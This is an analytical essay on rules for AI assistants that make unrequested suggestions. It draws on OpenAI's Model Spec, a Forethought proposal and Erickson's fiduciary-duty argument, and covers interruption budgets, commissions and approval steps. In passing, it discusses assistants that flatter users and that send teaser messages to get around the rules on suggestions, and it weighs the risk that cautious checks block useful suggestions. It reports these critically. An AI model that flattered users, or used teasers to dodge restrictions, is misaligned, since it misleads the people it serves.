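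Suggestions that are worthwhile individually can also be harmful together. If the first message of the day is worth 1 point, and each later one is worth 0.2 less than the one before because the user is getting tired of them, the first five are worth 3 points in total, but 20 are worth −18. An assistant that judges every message as if it were the first of the day will send all 20. Tang and colleagues recommend a cumulative budget for interruptions, like the limit on questions that Zhang and colleagues tested. Grave warnings should not count towards it, or a user might miss one because the assistant had used up the day's budget on restaurant suggestions.

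A company can most easily abuse the rule by counting its own gains as benefits. In the worked example, speaking to the user who had said nothing was worth −1.3. If the company adds 2 points because a notification brings people back to the app, the total becomes 0.7 and the assistant sends the message, even though the added points don't reflect any benefit to the user. Tang and colleagues warn that engagement, trust and acceptance should be observed and interpreted, not automatically maximised.

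Acceptance is the most tempting substitute for measuring whether a suggestion helped, although people often accept bad suggestions. Fu and colleagues' system relies heavily on acceptance, both in training and in deciding when to speak. Tang and colleagues point out that acceptance data are also one-sided, because a company can see when users reject a suggestion but not when they needed one that its assistant never made.

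A better way to measure the benefit is to compare people who received a suggestion with similar people who didn't. An notes that health apps already do this by randomly varying when they send prompts and measuring an agreed outcome. A company could randomly withhold half of its messages about cheaper internet providers and check after three months whether the people who received them were paying less than those who didn't. It could not ethically withhold warnings about dangerous drug combinations in the same way.

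## Which rules should differ between suggesting and answering?

A company that weighs a message's benefits against its harms can usually find numbers to justify sending it. Published rules are harder to bend, because outsiders can check whether the assistant follows them. OpenAI has published such rules for its models, and researchers have proposed others for AI that gives advice. Most of these rules are meant for assistants responding to a request, so they need some adapting for one that makes suggestions unasked.

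### Helping people reflect without deciding for them

OpenAI's Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026, is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company trains its models to follow the document but admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This often applies to unrequested suggestions, because the user has given no instructions about them.

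*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Model Spec passage closest to this problem. Under it, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more slowly. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it later. GPT "can surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but it must not act as though the user has already made the choice it expects.

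In the savings pair, the assistant might predict, perhaps correctly, that the user would choose shares after reading about long-term returns. Under this passage, it could mention the low interest and the risk of a fall in prices, but it could not write as if the user had already chosen the fund. The same would apply if the user had asked. The passage is much less helpful for deciding whether to mention savings at all, since its only guidance on timing is the phrase "when appropriate".

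日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new and previous texts, describes several rules about human agency, meaning people's ability to understand their situation, decide and act. If a user wants to learn a skill but asks GPT to do the work, GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. It must also distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. If an assistant guesses from someone's spending that they enjoy risk, it should therefore not write "since you like taking risks" when it recommends a fund.

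In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI wants GPT to ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding, because placing the order without comment would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems open to this criticism, because the user gave both instructions and the assistant should obviously ask which one applies. The case would be harder if the user had never mentioned impulse buying, but the assistant had read the user's message to their sister about money worries. Good advisers might disagree about whether to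 say anything. A company that wants its models to judge when to speak unasked needs examples like this, along with its reasons for preferring one response. Mowshowitz nevertheless finds the new document similar in approach to the old one, which he considers solid.

### Side effects and sales

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. A user can explicitly override a user-level rule, but nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation. Controlling side effects was a root-level rule in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. For example, an assistant asked to clean up someone's email should archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

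The October 2026 version moves this rule to the user level. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT now needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that affect other people in ways social norms would not accept. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice because of what users could already authorise.

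OpenAI's 2025 examples of side effects include purchases, sent emails and deleted files, all actions the software takes itself. A user's decision to stop taking a tablet after reading a message does not fit that list. The document treats a wrong medication dose as an error in carrying out a task, and says assistants can reduce the impact of such errors by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information to decide for themselves. So when an assistant only makes a suggestion, most of the protection has to come from the message's content.

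The 2025 version also forbids the assistant, at root level, to pursue revenue or extra sales for OpenAI. In its example, a user on the free plan is curious about upgrading but says money is tight. The approved reply compares the plans and explains that the free one may be enough. The assistant may steer people towards a paid option only if this clearly fits their "explicit goals and circumstances". That test is harder to meet in an unprompted message, because the user may not have stated any goal.

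But the ban protects users only from the commercial interests of OpenAI and other model providers. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and OpenAI approves of a reply that follows these instructions. If a bank builds an assistant on GPT, its customers can't conclude from the Model Spec that the assistant recommends the bank's fund on merit. Outsiders also can't confirm every promise by reading replies, since OpenAI says some of its commitments concern the intent behind its training and go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

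### When an adviser with integrity would speak

Forethought spent a couple of days drafting tentative text that a company could add to a document like the Model Spec. Under this proposal, the bar for raising something the user did not ask about depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. The assistant should consider whether a person with integrity would feel they really ought to mention the point. Before questioning how a user has framed a decision, it should also consider whether the user would thank it, now or in hindsight. It should leave out points the user would find preachy or irrelevant, and its main job is still to help with the user's question.

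In one of Forethought's imagined conversations, an executive at OpenAI has to divide computing power among four teams and is about to enter a meeting where each will lobby for more. The assistant first asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. The executive says there is no time for a longer process, so the assistant recommends giving more to the team that works on making AI safe, and admits that it is partly thinking of the benefit to society. When the executive rejects this and wants help justifying a small allocation, the assistant says it disagrees and then helps. A proactive assistant could likewise raise a subject once and accept a refusal, instead of sending the same advice every week.

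Receptiveness is the weakest part of the proposal. The user in the medicine pair may prefer the dangerous message to the careful one, so an assistant that wrote what people were ready to hear could tell them to stop the tablets. Receptiveness can reasonably limit how often the assistant offers optional tips, but it should not affect whether the assistant warns a user about a grave danger, and it is not evidence that advice is correct.

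Forethought wrote its text for users already seeking advice on a decision. An extra point in a reply has to be worth the time it takes to read a few more sentences, while a notification also has to be worth interrupting someone who may be at work or asleep.

### Loyalty as well as care

A careful adviser can still put their own interests first. Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often owe a stricter obligation, called a fiduciary duty, because they could easily take advantage of people who depend on their expertise. They must act in the client's best interest and may not profit at the client's expense without consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that conversational AI should meet the same standard.

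Under this proposal, an assistant would have to act in good faith, keep users' information private and disclose conflicts of interest, though it could make honest mistakes. If someone asks about small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders, the assistant should disclose the funding, perhaps at the top of its message. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would think the AI was compromised by its ownership, finances or political incentives. If the conflict is serious enough, the assistant may decline to answer and explain why. The company could still try to keep people using the product, but only where this does not conflict with users' interests.

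Erickson derives these duties from the way companies design assistants. A product that seems to understand people, pay attention to them and know enough to advise them has responsibilities that an ordinary tool does not. A message that begins "I noticed your internet bill has gone up" makes the assistant seem attentive, so the argument applies at least as well to suggestions as to answers. But a fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship. A lawyer must be loyal even when the client asked the question, and under this standard an assistant would have to be too.

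One objection is that an assistant is a tool, and a tool such as a hammer owes nobody loyalty. Erickson replies that the companies would bear the duty, and that assistants, unlike hammers, give people personal advice about every part of their lives. This seems right. Erickson also rejects the complaint that the duty is impractical, arguing that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint but manage to meet it. That is less convincing, because a law firm can turn away a client whose interests conflict with those of an existing one, while an assistant may serve the buyer and the seller of the same house, or both partners in a divorce. Its maker would at least have to stop information and advice from leaking between their accounts. Erickson is arguing for a principle, and nobody has yet tested a product built on it.

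### Rules for each step from answering to acting

The table gives rules for the five steps from a direct answer to an action the assistant takes and then reports. If a rule comes from a particular source, the table names that source. The other rules are inferences from the proposals, the law and the experiments.

| Step | Evidence required | Reasons and data disclosed | Conflicts of interest | Alternatives offered | Approval and reversibility | Ease of switching off |
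|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Enough to answer this question safely for this user | The main reason, and any private data the user may not expect | Erickson: disclose them, or decline to answer if they are serious | Forethought: mention good options that the question left out | No approval needed for a reply | The user can stop asking |
| Answer with an unrequested addition | Enough to show that the addition suits this user | Forethought: say openly that it is a separate point | Erickson: disclose them with the addition | Include leaving things as they are | No purchase button until the user wants to go further | One instruction ends additions on that subject |
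| Suggestion during a task | Enough to justify interrupting or changing the task | What in the task prompted it | No payment may prompt the suggestion | Include finishing the task as planned | OpenAI: get approval before going beyond the agreed task | Ignoring the suggestion leaves the task unchanged |
| Message out of the blue | Enough to show that it is better than silence and better than waiting | The source, why now, and what the assistant has not checked | No payment may prompt the message or affect its advice | Include doing nothing, and the best option that earns the provider nothing | A pause before any step that is hard to reverse | One tap ends messages on that subject; grave warnings have their own setting |
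| Action first, report afterwards | Clear evidence that the action fits the user's instructions | A full record of what the assistant did and why | No gain for the provider without the user's specific consent | Include restoring the earlier situation | OpenAI: stay within the agreed limits and prefer reversible steps | OpenAI: permission expires unless the user renews it |

How much an assistant needs to know before recommending something depends on the stakes. A bad restaurant tip spoils an evening, so the assistant can send one on fairly thin evidence. Before recommending a particular fund, it must know whether the user can bear a loss, no matter who raised the subject. Financial regulators already require the same of brokers. If the user didn't ask about the fund, the assistant must also meet a further condition, because it could have stayed silent or waited until it knew more.

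If the assistant still thinks the $10,000 is worth mentioning, a message that follows these rules might read: "Your savings account pays 0.5% interest. I saw this on your bank statement, but I don't know whether this money is for emergencies. If it is, you could leave it where it is or look for an account that pays more. Shares could fall just when you need the money. We earn nothing from any of these choices." A button below the message would let the user stop messages about savings. The message tells the user something useful without recommending the fund, and it is short enough to read on a phone.

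The rules on payment become stricter when the assistant makes a suggestion unasked, because disclosing a commission helps less when the user sees only one option. A company could test its compliance by running the software twice on the same data, once with the real commissions and once with every commission set to zero. If a notification about the fund appears only in the run with commissions, the commission caused it.

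OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), its release notes in Filipino, describe ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November. Before a dot pays for anything, the user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This is a strong check on what the user is buying. If the assistant suggested the purchase unasked, the approval screen should also repeat the reason for the suggestion and show what happens if the user buys nothing.

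In its 2025 rules, OpenAI says an assistant and its user should agree which goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend and when it must ask. The assistant must keep to these limits even if it thinks exceeding them would be in the user's best interest, and its permission to act must expire after a set time. Putting a time limit on standing goals for suggestions would be sensible too. Someone who asked in October to spend less may have forgotten this by the following summer, and a message asking whether to continue would take a few seconds to answer. But asking too often would backfire, and OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations teach people to approve everything.

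### What an answer owes that a suggestion may not

Some obligations are stricter when an assistant is answering, because it has to respond to the question. A user who writes "Could my tablets be making me dizzy, and should I stop them?" needs to hear that dizziness is a known side effect, that stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and that a pharmacist or doctor can advise on what to do. A reply that only tells them to see a doctor leaves half of their question unanswered. An unprompted message could reasonably say less, because the user hasn't asked a specific question.

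An answer also has to be reasonably complete. An assistant that suggests a cheaper internet provider unasked doesn't have to review every household bill. But if the user asks for the best uses of $10,000 and the reply leaves out paying off a credit card at 20% interest, the user may assume the list is complete and stop looking. Leaving out an option is therefore usually worse in an answer than in a suggestion, though both should mention the risks.

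A question may also contain a mistake. A user might ask, "Since the government insures my savings, which share fund should I move them to?" Insurance on bank deposits does not cover a fall in share prices, so a reply that only named a fund would leave a dangerous belief uncorrected. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should treat false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). When the assistant makes a suggestion unasked, the doubtful premises are its own, such as an assumption that the money is idle. It should state them so that the user can correct them.

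People also reveal in their questions what they hope to hear. If someone asks, "This fund looks great, should I put my reserve into it?", the model can easily please them by agreeing. Constantin reports that OpenAI tells its models not to say what they think people want to hear, and to approach questions objectively unless a user asks them to take a side. A model can flatter users in notifications too, but the pull towards agreement is more direct when a user has just expressed an opinion. A company that checked its suggestions thoroughly but assumed its answers were safe would miss these faults.

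### Would the rules make assistants timid?

A company that has to check, explain and justify every suggestion may send very few. That would hurt people who don't know what to ask, who benefit most from proactive assistants.

Most suggestions have low stakes and need little checking, and an assistant can often state a fact when it lacks the evidence for a recommendation. Whether checking suggestions does more good than harm depends on which ones are blocked. Suppose the checks block 100 messages about money. Each bad message would have lost someone $300, and each good one would have gained someone $200. If 70 of the messages were bad, the checks prevent $21,000 of losses and forgo $6,000 of gains. If only 30 were bad, they prevent $9,000 of losses and forgo $14,000 of gains. Companies should therefore review a sample of the messages that their assistants did not send.

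This objection is still partly right. Users can complain about bad suggestions but rarely learn of good ones they never received, so a cautious company will still tend to block too many. A duty to volunteer warnings corrects this for grave dangers, but nothing in the table corrects it for suggestions about better savings accounts or cheaper broadband.

### Are the rules paternalistic?

The rules limit what the company's software sends unasked, but leave people free to ask about anything and to do as they like with the reply. Someone might object that adults can judge a tip about shares for themselves and do not need a company to filter it, but a user who enjoys bold investment ideas can still request them. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people who are making a mistake but letting them make it. Forethought likewise wants the assistant to help with decisions it disagrees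 with, unless helping would break its rules against causing harm.

Erickson takes a similar view of requests for things that may harm the person asking. If someone wants to know which vape is best, the assistant can mention the risks and still answer. Erickson admits it is difficult to say which harms an assistant should prevent, and suggests considering how severe and likely they are, whether they are sudden or gradual, and whether they affect other people.

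Two rules remain somewhat paternalistic. Grave warnings have their own setting, so a user who turns off all other health messages will still receive them until they change that setting too. An assistant that never advises stopping a prescribed drug without medical advice will sometimes frustrate a person who understands the risk and wants a plain opinion. These restrictions seem justified, because a mistake could kill someone and the user can still act without the assistant's approval. People who value independence more than safety will disagree, and more evidence about drugs would not resolve that disagreement.

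### Getting the user to ask

An assistant could avoid the rules on suggestions by sending a teaser, such as "Want to know what your $10,000 could be earning?" If the user taps "yes", the company could treat the assistant's recommendation of a share fund as an answer. The risk is realistic, since in March 2026 OpenAI updated a model to reduce teaser-style phrases in its replies, including "You'll never believe…"

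A rule based on who first raised the subject can close most of this gap. If the assistant did, its recommendation should follow the rules for suggestions even after the user says yes. EU finance law already takes a similar approach to clients who respond to a personalised invitation. Mowshowitz also reports a new note in the Model Spec that GPT should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Using the user's question to get around restrictions would arguably violate it.

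Asking first can still be good practice, since a user who says yes has shown they want the advice. But the assistant should disclose where it got its information, include the option of doing nothing, and keep commissions out of the decision.

The objection still has some merit where influence is slower or less visible. A button marked "Ask me about investing" is a suggestion if the assistant shows it only to people with large cash balances, but if everyone sees it, a tap on it is close to an ordinary question. If a user ignores a teaser and asks about shares three weeks later, the company can confirm from its records that it sent the teaser, but not whether the teaser influenced the question. Any time limit for treating the two as connected would be arbitrary, though a company could reasonably choose a few days.

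### Conversations that mix both

Most real exchanges contain both answers and suggestions. For example, a user asks why their internet bill went up, and the assistant explains that a discount has ended and adds that another provider is cheaper. The user asks how much they would save, and the assistant gives a figure and suggests moving the mobile phone contract as well. This conversation as a whole can't be classified as either asked or unasked.

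The company can classify each recommendation instead. The explanation of the discount is an answer. The other provider and the phone contract are unrequested additions, so the assistant should present them as separate points and disclose any commission. The assistant should answer the question about savings fully, including any fee for leaving the current provider, but the original suggestion still counts as unrequested.

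Software will sometimes confuse suggestions with answers, and so would people. "What should I do with my money?" is a request, but it leaves the assistant to choose almost everything it recommends. Drawing the line more carefully therefore can't fully answer this objection. A company can make the line matter less by using the stricter rules on disclosure and payment in doubtful cases, since an extra sentence about a commission does little harm in an answer. The rules about interruptions are easier to apply, because the company always knows whether the user had opened a conversation or was sent a notification.
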